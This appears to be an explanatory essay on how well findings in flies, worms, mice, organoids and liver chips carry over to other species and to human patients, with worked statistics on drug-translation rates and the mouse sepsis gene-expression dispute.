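Other insects generally lack *bicoid*, even though a fly's whole head depends on it. The argument from dependence, which worked for the genetic code, would have predicted that they share it. It may have failed here because the genes that act after *bicoid* only need some signal from the front of the egg, and any protein that switches on the right ones could provide it. Predicting whether other species share a mechanism therefore requires knowing whether something else could do the same job, as well as how much depends on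 it.

The anatomy of the early fly embryo was also a reason for caution about generalizing to other animals. The embryo is unusual in having thousands of nuclei in a single cell, so a protein that acts inside the nucleus can spread from one nucleus to the next. In most animals, the embryo has already divided into separate cells by this stage. The general idea of a morphogen still carried over. Cells in both flies and vertebrates release related signalling proteins, which spread between cells and have different effects at different concentrations.

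### A worm with 959 cells

Brenner, who had helped discover messenger RNA, thought by the early 1960s that the main problems of bacterial genetics were nearly solved, and he decided to move on to development and the nervous system. He wanted an animal "small enough to be handled in large numbers, like a micro-organism", with few enough cells to study each one. He chose the roundworm *C. elegans*, which matures in three to four days, eats *E. coli* and survives freezing. Most worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so a single mutant can found a stock, and researchers can use the occasional males to cross stocks. By 1974 he had described about 100 genes that affect the worm's movement or shape.

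The worm is also transparent. John Sulston and colleagues watched its cells divide under a microscope and by 1983 had traced the ancestry of every cell back to the fertilised egg. The pattern is almost identical in every worm. A hermaphrodite makes 1,090 body cells, of which 131 die at predictable times, leaving 959.

This family tree made missing or extra cells obvious, although nobody could have used it to predict the fates of human cells, which vary from one embryo to another. Robert Horvitz and his students looked for mutants in which the 131 cells survived, and found that two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, must work for a cell to die. A third, *ced-9*, keeps other cells alive. In 1992 David Vaux and colleagues put the human gene *BCL2* into worms and prevented some of the deaths. Too much *BCL2* was already known to keep cells alive in a human cancer of white blood cells, and the gene proved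 to be a relative of *ced-9*. The proteins encoded by *ced-3* and *ced-4* also have human relatives, but in human cells the signal to die often passes through a leak from the mitochondria that the worm does not seem to need.

The transplanted gene was strong evidence because it tested function as well as similarity, as the mouse *Pax6* experiment later did. The worm also lacks some things that flies and humans share. For example, it has most of the signalling proteins known from the fly but no working equivalent of the Hedgehog system. A biologist who studied only the worm might have concluded that animals don't need Hedgehog signalling.

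### The wiring diagram

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner published a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system. They had cut worms into thousands of slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed each nerve fibre from one to the next. The diagram covered all 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses between them, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscle. Forty years later, nobody can use it to predict the worm's behaviour in general.

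A simple model of the voltage V of neuron i shows what is missing:

C dVᵢ/dt = −g(Vᵢ − E) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

C, g and E describe the neuron's own membrane. The function f describes how much chemical transmitter neuron j releases at a given voltage, w is the effect of that transmitter on neuron i, and h is the strength of an electrical junction. The wiring diagram shows which values of w and h are probably not zero, and the number of synapses gives a rough idea of their size. The diagram doesn't show the sign of w, which determines whether the transmitter excites neuron i or inhibits it.

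Knowing which transmitter a neuron releases is also not enough to tell whether a connection excites or inhibits. One of the worm's smell neurons releases glutamate onto two others, and excites one while inhibiting the other because the two have different receptors. Connection strengths also change with conditions such as hunger, because serotonin, dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides alter how neurons respond. These substances can drift to neurons that have no synapse with the one that released them, adding terms to the equation that an electron microscope would not reveal.

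Francesco Randi and colleagues directly measured how neurons affect one another in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording activity across the worm's head, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. The responses differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. In mutants that cannot release neuropeptides normally, some of these responses disappeared, including fast ones between neurons with no direct connection. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomical models did.

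Later work with the same atlas gives mixed evidence on how well the wiring diagram explains signalling. Sophie Dvali and colleagues found that neurons which form a group in the wiring often do not form one in the measured signals, and that the most connected neurons in the diagram are not the most influential. But Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow accounted for much of the signalling with a model that used only the connections in the diagram and learned their strengths from recordings. Some predictions based on the diagram alone have also been successful. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues used it to calculate which neurons the worm should need to control its muscles. These included PDB, a neuron with no known function, and destroying it did disturb the worm's larger turns.

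The wiring diagram therefore seems most useful as a constraint on a model that also needs other measurements. A complete list of the worm's parts and connections is not enough to predict its behaviour. The comparison with artificial networks is inexact because their parameters also include the sign and strength of every connection, and it is unclear how hard prediction would be if these were known for the worm.

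### RNA interference

In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues injected worms with RNA that matched a muscle gene. Each strand had little effect alone, but the two strands paired silenced the gene and made the worms twitch. A few molecules per cell were enough. Researchers could soon silence almost any worm gene by feeding the animals bacteria that made matching double-stranded RNA, and similar methods worked in flies.

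The same technique failed in most mammalian cells. Long double-stranded RNA, which many viruses produce, triggers a defence in mammals that shuts down protein production throughout the cell and often kills it. A researcher who tried the worm method on human cells would have seen sick cells and no specific silencing of the targeted gene, and could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that mammals lack RNA interference. By 2000 there was some evidence that mammals have it, because two groups had used long double-stranded RNA to silence genes in mouse eggs and early embryos, where the antiviral response is weak or absent.

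Work on flies suggested a way around the problem. In fly extracts, an enzyme cuts the long RNA into pieces of about 21 to 23 bases, and another protein uses one strand of each piece to find and cut the matching messenger RNA. In 2001 Sayda Elbashir, Thomas Tuschl and colleagues made the short pieces themselves and put them into human cells. The pieces were too short to trigger much of the antiviral response, and they silenced the genes they matched.

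People share the worm's machinery for silencing genes with RNA, but the method used to trigger it in worms does not work in people. Worms also amplify the silencing RNA and pass it from cell to cell, which mammals cannot do to the same extent. Doctors therefore cannot treat patients by feeding them bacteria that make the RNA. The first drug to use RNA silencing, approved in 2018, delivers short RNA to the liver in fatty particles.

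### Stocks, databases and sharing

Many animals share the natural advantages of the fly and worm but never became model organisms. *Repertoires* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2016) uses the word "repertoire" for the combination of skills, materials and institutions that lets a group of researchers outlast a single project. In a later book, Ankeny and Leonelli argue that the famous species became popular for reasons other than being objectively the best material. The worm's repertoire includes a standard strain, a centre that keeps and sends out mutants, shared databases, a custom of circulating results before publication, and long-term government funding. Some machine-learning groups now share suites of trained neural networks in a similar spirit.

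Sharing flies would be hard to sustain if each laboratory had to pay to keep thousands of living stocks, so researchers depend on stock centres. Some of these centres closed in the 1990s for lack of funds, and research suffered until geneticists lobbied two American agencies to support one of them jointly and it began to charge its users.

It is hard to say how much of the success this explains. Castle's flies are good evidence that the animal alone was not enough. But Ankeny and Leonelli's examples of slower progress, the chicken and the frog *Xenopus laevis*, also have more complicated genetics, so they do not separate the community's contribution from the animal's. A repertoire is also better at explaining why an organism yields many results than why those results hold in other species. Stock centres made it easier to find the homeobox in flies, and gene databases later made it easier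 to check other species, but stock centres do not explain why mice have the homeobox too.

Critics say that this success has narrowed biology. In 2016 Quanta Magazine reported complaints that researchers concentrate on about seven animals out of an estimated nine million species. The biologist Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado, who studies a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a fragment, wanted about half a dozen new model organisms. Publication counts support the complaint only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a survey of 817,239 publications in which the share using model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. In the journal *Genetics*, however, the share of papers on other species has fallen greatly since 1960. Funding has also moved away from the simpler model organisms. In *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, Yang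 and Du (2025) searched the NIH's main research grants for yeast, the worm and the fly, and estimated that each one's share in 2025 would be 44–69% below its peak since 2000.

A more serious objection is that the traits that make an animal convenient may also make it unrepresentative. Bolker argued in 1995 that choosing animals that develop quickly and reliably in a laboratory favours unusual kinds of development. *Bicoid* fits this argument, and so does the fact that flies have few genes that can compensate for each other's loss. Breaking a fly gene therefore usually has a visible effect, which is partly why the 1980 screen worked so well. When researchers disabled the corresponding genes in mice, losing some that had seemed important had no obvious effect, possibly because a related gene compensated. Developmental biologists now check what they have learned from the fly against the red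 flour beetle and a cricket, whose embryos are more typical of insects.

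## The mouse and the failure of treatments to carry over to people

Fly and worm geneticists could usually check a finding in another species within a few years. Drug developers rely more heavily on the mouse, using it as a surrogate in Bolker's sense, in place of patients who cannot yet safely receive a treatment. Often they use a disease model, a mouse altered or bred to show something resembling a human disease. If a drug helps the mice, somebody has to decide whether to try it on people. Most drugs that help mice never become approved treatments, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the mouse.

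### How often treatments carry over

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) give the broadest recent estimate in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They collected 122 systematic reviews that had followed treatments from animals to people, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached human studies, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had won approval. More than half of the 281 were for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and only 1% of these won approval. Without them, the approval rate would be about 10%.

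Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems inconsistent with 5% approval. The figure covers 62 treatments, each with at least five animal studies. About 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. For each treatment, they calculated the ratio between the shares of positive studies in animals and in people, then pooled the ratios to get 0.86. This doesn't mean that animal results matched human results 86% of the time, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If one drug succeeded half as often in people as in animals and another succeeded twice as often, the pooled ratio could be 1, which would look like perfect agreement. Some of the clinical studies were also small and had no control group, and a study counted as positive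 if its authors described it that way. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that animal studies and early trials agree partly because they have the same weaknesses. For 49 of the treatments, the first published animal study came after the first clinical trial, so it wasn't a prediction of that trial's result.

In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,257 small-animal studies from 1990 to 2010, all on acute injuries such as burns and spinal cord damage. About 70% of the studies used rats and 23% used mice. For 251 studies, or 20%, the reviewers found evidence that the treatment had gone on to human trials. They could classify the outcomes of 83 drugs from those studies. Only three, or 3.6%, were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury tested in the animals. Regulators approved another 29 for something else, and 15 clearly failed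 in trials. The 83 exclude drugs that never reached a trial, so the success rate for everything tested in animals is presumably lower. Even treatments with extensive animal evidence could fail in people. Progesterone helped rodents with brain injuries in dozens of studies but did not help patients in two trials with about 2,000 people in total.

### What an approval rate measures

Approval rates don't measure how often results in mice mislead researchers, because a drug that would help patients can still fail if doctors give it too late or at the wrong dose, if the trial is too small, or if the company runs out of money. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual measures of a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of drugs that work in people that also worked in animals. Specificity is the share of drugs that fail in people that also failed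 in animals. Calculating either requires human results for drugs that failed in animals, but companies rarely run such trials, so nobody knows how many good drugs have been wrongly rejected because of results in mice.

Approvals can at best estimate a different quantity, the chance that a drug works in people given that it worked in animals. This depends on how many of the candidate drugs were any good to begin with. If p is the share of candidates that would work in people, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance is

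sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Suppose that 2% of candidate drugs would work in people, and that mouse tests were right for 80% of the drugs that would work and 80% of those that wouldn't. Then a drug that passed in mice would have a chance of 0.016/(0.016 + 0.196), or about 7.5%, of working in people. That is almost four times the original 2%, but more than nine in ten of the drugs that passed would still fail in people. If instead 5% of candidates would work and mouse tests were right only half the time for each group, 5% of the drugs that passed would work. An approval rate of about 5% therefore doesn't show whether mouse tests are useful.

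Side effects are easier to score because researchers can look for each one in people whether or not it appeared in the animals. Leenaars and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 72% from older data that J. T. Litchfield collected on rats and dogs. But success rates ranged from 0 to 100% across the 121 publications they reviewed, partly because researchers measured success in different ways. They also warn that much of the evidence is old and at high risk of bias.

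Individual cases show more clearly why treatments fail. Sometimes the experiments were poor. Sometimes the animals did not really have the patients' disease, or their bodies responded differently to the same drug.

### Poor experiments

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the neurons that control muscles. Mutations in a gene called *SOD1* cause about 3% of cases, and the standard mouse for testing ALS drugs carries 23 copies of a mutated human *SOD1*. By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer. Only one of the drugs, riluzole, had helped patients, and it extended their lives by perhaps two months.

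Scott, Kranz and colleagues tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 mice at a non-profit institute in Massachusetts, as they reported in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS* (2008). None of the drugs worked, including several that other laboratories had reported as effective. To find out how easily chance could produce such reports, the researchers took the lifespans of more than 2,000 untreated mice. A computer picked mice at random, labelled some "treated" and others "control", and compared the average lifespans of the two groups. With four mice in each group, the averages differed by more than 5% in 58% of the runs.

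Some of these mice had died of infections or injuries rather than ALS, and others had lost copies of the mutated gene and so had a milder disease. When the researchers excluded both kinds, the false effects fell to 36% of runs. Mice from the same litter tend to die at similar ages, so they also divided litters evenly between the groups, which lowered the figure to 30%. False effects almost disappeared when they also used 24 mice per group, whereas most published studies had used between five and ten. The researchers concluded that 69 of 81 published effects were small enough to be noise, and they retested some of the best-known drugs with larger groups.

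| Drug | Published change in lifespan (mice per group) | Change on retesting (mice per group) |
|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | +49% (24–28) | +1.9% (40) |
| Celecoxib | +25% (27–28) | +0.5% (90) |
| Creatine | +20% (12) | +0.7% (40) |
| Minocycline | +16% (7) | −0.6% (48) |
| Ceftriaxone | +11% (20) | +1.0% (63) |
| Riluzole | +10% (8) | +2.0% (40) |

None of the differences on retesting was statistically significant. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline had also failed in patients, so careful mouse experiments would have given the same answer as the human trials, and sooner. Scott and colleagues point out that this could be taken as a sign that the mouse is a good predictor, but the evidence is weak, because if no drug can help the mouse, its results will match those of every failed trial. Riluzole, the one drug known to help people, had no detectable effect, although an effect as small as the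 human one would have been hard to detect even in groups of this size.

Stroke research had similar problems. The drug NXY-059 reduced brain damage in rats and monkeys, and its supporters thought the animal work was unusually thorough. In 2006, a trial with about 1,700 patients found a slight reduction in disability, but a second trial with more than 3,000 found none. Malcolm Macleod and colleagues then pooled the animal experiments and found much smaller benefits in the experiments that assigned animals to treatment at random. If a researcher chooses which animals get the drug, or knows which ones got it when measuring the damage, small unconscious preferences can add up to an apparent effect.

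Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of 37 stroke treatments that suggests such problems are common. The benefits shrank between animal studies and early human trials, and again between early trials and large ones. Species differences cannot explain the second drop, since both kinds of trial used people. Weak methods and small samples are a better explanation, and they probably account for some of the first drop too.

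### Poor disease models

Even a careful experiment is of little use to patients if the mouse's disease differs too much from theirs. Scott and colleagues worried that the ALS mouse's 23 copies of a mutated *SOD1* gene might make its disease so aggressive that only a drug acting directly on *SOD1* could slow it. Tofersen, a drug of that kind, reduces the amount of SOD1 protein that cells make, and it lengthened the lives of rodents with the mutated gene. The American regulator approved it in 2023 for patients with *SOD1* mutations because it lowered a marker of nerve damage, although its main trial had not shown a clear effect on symptoms. So the mouse may be a reasonable stand-in for the few patients who share its mutation, but the earlier trials mostly enrolled ALS patients in general, few of whom had it.

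Almost all ALS patients have clumps of another protein, TDP-43, in their motor neurons. Researchers therefore bred mice with a mutated form of TDP-43, and these mice also lost motor neurons and grew weak. But mice of one widely used strain died because their gut muscles failed and their bowels became blocked. A drug that made them live longer might have done so by treating the gut.

Alzheimer's disease is a harder case because part of the mouse result carried over to people. Patients' brains contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid and tangles of a protein called tau, and many of their neurons die. Researchers gave mice human genes with mutations that cause rare inherited forms of the disease. These mice develop plaques and do poorly on memory tests, but the commonly used strains have no tangles and lose few neurons. In 1999 Dale Schenk and colleagues reported that vaccinating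 such mice against amyloid prevented plaques in young animals and reduced them in older ones. Other groups soon found that vaccinated mice also did better on memory tests.

The company Elan stopped its trial of the vaccine in 2002 after about 6% of the vaccinated patients developed inflammation of the brain. Doctors followed some of the patients until they died. In a few of them the vaccine had removed almost all the plaques, yet they had severe dementia at the end of their lives. The mice had correctly shown that an immune attack can clear plaques, but they could not show what clearing them would do in a brain that had already lost many neurons. Later antibodies that remove amyloid do slow the disease in its early stages, though only modestly. A researcher who reproduces one visible sign of a disease still has to show that the rest of the disease follows from it in the same way. (AI researchers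 who train language models to show a fault on purpose have a version of this problem.)

The age of the animals and the timing of treatment can also make a disease model misleading. Laboratories have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while many stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, researchers gave drugs to animals after about 9.5 minutes on average, whereas patients received them after about 19.4 minutes. A drug that works only in the first ten minutes would seem effective in the animals but not in the patients, even if it acted on their bodies in the same way.

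### Species and laboratory differences

In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a protein on T cells, and activated the cells without the second signal they normally need. In rats a similar antibody had mainly made regulatory T cells multiply, which restrain the immune system, and had relieved arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram without serious harm, and the men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less. Within hours their T cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals and their organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

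TeGenero had reason to trust the monkeys, because the part of CD28 to which the antibody attaches is the same in monkeys and people. But in 2010 David Eastwood and colleagues found that the two species differ in which cells carry CD28. People have many T cells that remember past infections and respond quickly to new ones. These cells carry CD28 in people and were probably the source of the flood, but the corresponding cells in the monkeys had lost it. Steel recommends comparing the two species at one stage, but how useful that is depends on which stage is chosen. The company had compared how the antibody binds, and the species differed in what happened after binding.

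Another reason the rats were misleading is that laboratory rodents live in clean cages and encounter few infections, so they have few memory T cells of any kind. This shortage comes from how people keep them and may not be true of the species.

Some differences between mice and people are unrelated to housing. Natalizumab works against multiple sclerosis in both animals and people, but in some patients it allows a virus to cause a severe brain infection. Ineichen and colleagues note that the animal studies missed this because rodents do not carry the virus. Mice also tolerate far more endotoxin, a poison from the walls of certain bacteria, than people do. A lethal dose for most mouse strains is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram has reportedly sent a person into shock.

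### The sepsis dispute

The difference in tolerance made researchers wonder how well mice can model sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and other severe inflammation in people. By 2013 doctors had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and all had failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, measured which genes become more or less active to investigate whether relying on mice had caused these failures.

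They used white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers who had received a little endotoxin, and compared them with mice that had been injured, burned or given endotoxin. They selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people in any of the three conditions, and 4,918 of these had a measured counterpart in mice. They took each gene's largest change over time and calculated R² between conditions, which is 1 if the changes in one condition have a perfect linear relationship with those in another and 0 if they have none.

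Changes in gene activity were closely correlated between injured and burned people (R² = 0.91), but R² between people and mice was never above 0.09. Only 47–63% of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, when chance alone would give 50%. The changes were not very similar across the different mouse conditions either. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice but took one to six months in patients.

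Takao and Miyakawa (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, looking only at genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species. Among these, 77–93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations between mice and people ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of genes. Suppose that 1,000 genes respond in people. In mice, 100 of them respond, 90 in the same direction as in people. The other 900 do not respond in mice, but measurement error makes about half of them appear to go up and half down, so about 450 match by chance. Counting all 1,000 genes gives 54% agreement, barely better than chance, while counting only the genes that respond in both species gives 90% from the same data.

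The gap looked wider than it was because Seok's group reported squared correlations and Takao and Miyakawa reported unsquared ones. Squaring 0.43 and 0.68 gives 0.18 and 0.46, which are still well above 0.09 but closer to it. Using ranks probably mattered little, since Seok's group got similar results when they tried it.

Which analysis is better depends on what a researcher wants to know. A drug developer who sees a gene respond in mice needs to know whether it will respond in people. Takao and Miyakawa's method can't be used to predict this because it discards every gene that responds in only one species, and identifying those genes requires the human data. Seok's group came closer to testing this when they repeated the analysis starting from the genes that had changed in mice, but the correlations involving mice still reached only 0.22. Takao and Miyakawa's result supports the narrower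 claim that when a gene responds in both species, it usually responds in the same way.

In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (2016), Weidner and colleagues thought that both groups had filtered the genes too subjectively. Their method ranks all the genes and tests whether groups with a shared function tend to change together, so nobody has to decide how large a change in a single gene must be to count. They found that some mouse models resembled the human conditions and others did not. This seems the most plausible of the three conclusions, since there was little reason to expect every way of making a mouse ill to mimic human illness equally well.

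These data could not have isolated the difference between species, however well they were analyzed. The burned patients had typically lost skin over about half of their bodies, while the mice had burns on a quarter of theirs. The patients also received surgery, fluids and many drugs. All the measurements came from blood cells, which may behave differently from the injured tissue. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* (2013), a commentary, nevertheless argued that there was no reason to expect mice to do better in any other field of medicine, a much broader claim than the data support. Critics of this kind often want to replace the animals with human tissue, but results from tissue can also fail to carry over to people.

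### Better experiments and wilder mice

Defenders of animal research often reply that laboratories should first do it properly. Researchers can assign animals at random, keep the person measuring the outcome from knowing which animals got the drug, and register the planned sample size and analysis in advance. Registration also makes it harder for failed experiments to go unreported. Many studies still lack these precautions. Entwistle and colleagues judged that only 18% of the injury studies were adequately randomised and 34% had blinded assessors. They cite a Danish survey in which the share of animal studies reporting blinded assessment rose from 24% in 2009 to 38% in 2018.

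Better methods would clearly prevent many false successes, but it is less clear that they would produce real ones. An American network of six laboratories recently tested six stroke treatments on 2,615 rodents, including old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure, using randomisation and blinding. Only uric acid passed, and an earlier trial of it in about 400 patients had been inconclusive. The ALS retests were also careful, and they found no effective drug. Both results suggest that rigour mostly shortens the list of candidates. That is still valuable to patients with a fatal disease, who may have time to join only one trial.

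In 2019 Stephan Rosshart, Barbara Rehermann and colleagues made laboratory mice more like wild ones by placing embryos of a standard laboratory strain in wild mothers. The pups had the genes of laboratory mice but the microbes of wild ones, including some that cause disease. The researchers then repeated two tests whose earlier results in laboratory animals had not carried over to people. An antibody like TGN1412 increased the number of regulatory T cells in ordinary laboratory mice, as it had in rats, but caused an inflammatory response in the mice with wild microbes. A treatment that blocks the inflammatory signal TNF saved ordinary mice from a lethal dose of endotoxin but did not save those with wild microbes. Similar treatments had failed in people with sepsis.

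Since both groups of mice had the same genes, part of the apparent difference between species came from how the mice were raised. However, the researchers already knew what had happened in people when they chose the two tests. A stronger test would be whether mice with wild microbes predict the results of human trials better than ordinary mice do, with the predictions made before the trials and preferably for several drugs. Mice with wild microbes are also more variable and harder to standardise, so using them would partly undo the advantages Bridges sought by spending a decade cleaning up his flies.

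### Finding mechanisms: cancer immunotherapy

Mice have a better record at revealing how the body works than at predicting whether a particular drug will help. In the 1990s immunologists disagreed about whether CTLA-4, a protein on T cells, activates the cells or restrains them. James Allison's group in Berkeley and Jeffrey Bluestone's in Chicago both found that it restrains them. In 1995 two other groups bred mice without CTLA-4, and the mice died within weeks as their T cells multiplied and invaded their organs. Allison reasoned that briefly blocking CTLA-4 might let T cells attack tumours. In 1996 Dana Leach, Matthew Krummel and Allison injected mice with an antibody that blocks CTLA-4, and many of the mice rejected their tumours.

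Ipilimumab, an antibody against human CTLA-4, became the first drug shown to lengthen the lives of patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. In a trial published in 2010, patients given the drug lived for a median of about 10 months, compared with 6.4 for those who received only an experimental vaccine. The mice without CTLA-4 had also foreshadowed the drug's main side effect, which is that the immune system often attacks the patient's bowel, skin or liver. Tasuku Honjo's group in Kyoto followed a similar path with PD-1, another restraint on T cells, and drugs that block it now treat many kinds of cancer.

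Mice were a much poorer guide to how doctors should use these drugs. The most common mouse melanoma hardly responded to blocking CTLA-4 alone, and Allison's group had to add a vaccine made from tumour cells to cure it. In the 2010 trial, ipilimumab worked by itself, and adding a different type of vaccine from the one used in mice did not help patients live longer.

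## Organoids and other human-tissue systems as replacements for animals

Researchers can now grow small pieces of gut, liver or brain from human cells, and since 2022 American law has let drug companies use results from such tissue in place of animal tests. Using human tissue avoids the biological differences between test animals and humans. But unlike a mouse, a piece of liver in a dish has no heart or kidneys and few immune cells.

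### Growing an organoid

An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that reproduces part of an organ's structure or function. Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into other types of cell. Researchers put them in a soft gel with some of the chemical signals they would receive in the body, and the cells arrange themselves into the tissue.

In 2009 Toshiro Sato, Hans Clevers and colleagues isolated single stem cells from the gut of a mouse, using a protein called LGR5 to identify them. Some of the cells grew into hollow balls with the same pockets and main cell types as the gut's lining. One of the researchers later told EMBL, a European biology laboratory, that they did not know at first whether the method would be useful beyond the gut. It also worked for other organs, because LGR5 marks certain stem cells there too. For organs that doctors cannot easily sample,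 such as the brain, researchers start from pluripotent stem cells, which can become any cell type in the body, and supply signals in roughly the order that an embryo would.

Organoids have been most convincing where a disease depends on one protein. People with cystic fibrosis have a faulty channel that should move salt out of cells, drawing water with it. Gut organoids from healthy people swell when a chemical opens the channel, while those from patients swell much less unless a drug restores the channel. In 2016 Johanna Dekkers, Jeffrey Beekman and colleagues reported that the amount of swelling under a drug correlated with how much patients with the same mutations had improved in clinical trials. Gut organoids were useful even though the disease does most of its damage in the lungs, because the drugs act on a channel that gut and lung cells share.

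The missing parts matter more for other questions. An organoid has no blood vessels, so oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface. In a ball of cells with radius R, the concentration at the centre is

c = c₀ − qR²/(6D)

where c₀ is the concentration at the surface, q is the rate at which each unit of volume uses oxygen, and D is how fast oxygen diffuses. Doubling the radius makes the drop four times as large. The centre runs out of oxygen when R reaches √(6Dc₀/q), which for active tissue is typically a few tenths of a millimetre. *Animal models in neuroscience with alternative approaches* adds that cells in the centre also struggle to get rid of waste, and that organoids tend to stay fetal-like. A brain organoid that resembles the brain of a fetus is an awkward stand-in for a patient with Alzheimer's disease.

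Organoids also vary because nobody controls exactly how the cells arrange themselves. Gaspard Pardon, who runs an organoid facility in Switzerland, says in EPFL's *The promise and limitations of organoids for scientific research* that people can reasonably question the model's relevance and "especially its reproducibility", though he thinks organoids are already useful.

### Organs on chips

An organ-on-a-chip relies less than an organoid does on cells arranging themselves. Engineers make a small block of clear polymer with channels in it, line the channels with living cells and pump fluid through them. In 2010 Dongeun Huh, Donald Ingber and colleagues built a lung chip with air on one side of a porous membrane and fluid on the other, and stretched the membrane rhythmically to imitate breathing.

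The liver chip made by the Boston company Emulate has two parallel channels separated by a porous membrane. The upper channel contains hepatocytes, the cells that do most of the liver's chemical work. The lower one contains three other types of liver cell, including Kupffer cells, the liver's resident immune cells. All of the cells come from human donors rather than stem cells, so immaturity is less of a problem than in organoids. However, hepatocytes gradually lose some of their functions outside the body, and after a week on the chip several genes for processing drugs were less active than in freshly thawed cells.

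A single chip cannot show how organs affect one another. The allergy drug terfenadine can disturb the heart's rhythm, but the liver normally converts it into a safer product before much of it reaches the heart. Some patients died after taking it with other drugs that block this conversion. Tests on heart tissue alone would have made terfenadine look dangerous for everyone, and tests on liver tissue alone would probably have missed the danger. *Recent advances in liver‐on‐chips* describes systems that connect several chips so that fluid passes from one organ to the next, but these systems are still far from a whole body. Christensen reports in *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam* that, according to the advocacy group Understanding Animal Research, chips cannot yet predict long-term effects or the response of a person's immune or hormone system.

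### Fialuridine and the liver-chip study

The standard example used to argue for testing drugs on human liver cells is fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had shown no sign of liver damage. According to R&D World, seven of 15 patients in a 1993 trial developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the two survivors needed transplants. Later work attributed at least part of the difference between humans and mice to a protein that carries the drug into human mitochondria but not into those of mice. Tests in some other animals would have revealed the danger, though. In 1998 researchers reported that woodchucks, which catch a virus related to hepatitis B, developed liver damage after several weeks on the drug.

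*Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of whether a chip could detect such drugs. Emulate led the study with scientists from two drug companies and Harvard. The team tested 27 drugs on 870 chips over 20 weeks, and the people who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which. The team looked for lower production of albumin, a protein the liver makes, release of an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver damage, and visible injury to the cells.

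Most of the drugs came from a list that a consortium of drug companies had drawn up for testing liver models, so Emulate did not choose them. The list had seven pairs of chemically similar drugs, one known to harm the liver and the other safer, plus six more harmful drugs. Ewart and colleagues left out one of the six because it probably acts through the immune system and would need a chip with more immune cells. They replaced another drug on the list because they couldn't buy it. They then added eight drugs that had passed animal tests but damaged people's livers. Tests on spheroids, which are simple balls of liver cells, also tend to miss the harm these drugs cause.

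In one of the pairs, fialuridine halved albumin production in cells from one donor at less than a tenth of the concentration found in patients' blood, while its safer relative had no such effect at 300 times the concentration in patients. The chip also distinguished the harmful drug from the safer one in the other six pairs.

To score each drug, the researchers divided the lowest concentration that harmed the cells by the highest concentration in patients' blood. They called a drug toxic if this ratio fell below a cut-off. When they had cells from two donors, they used the lower ratio.

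| Test | Cut-off | Toxic drugs flagged | Non-toxic drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, both donors | 50 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, both donors | 375 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, first donor only | 375 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| Spheroids | 2,250 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 3 of 3 |

The 87% sensitivity and 100% specificity in the study's abstract come from the 18 drugs tested on both donors' cells, although the abstract reports them "across a blinded set of 27" drugs. For all 27, tested on cells from the first donor, the sensitivity was 77%. Only 15 of the 18 drugs were toxic, so the 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from 61.5% to 96.0%. The specificity is much less certain, since it rests on the other three drugs. A test that wrongly flagged half of all harmless drugs would still clear all three one time in eight.

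Ewart and colleagues took the cut-off of 50 from an earlier study of spheroids. After correcting for the share of each drug that sticks to proteins in the blood and cannot act on cells, they chose a cut-off of 375 because it gave the highest sensitivity without false alarms. The 100% in the last three rows is therefore partly a result of that choice. The cut-off of 50 also gave no false alarms, which is somewhat reassuring, but a fair test of 375 would need drugs that weren't used to choose it.

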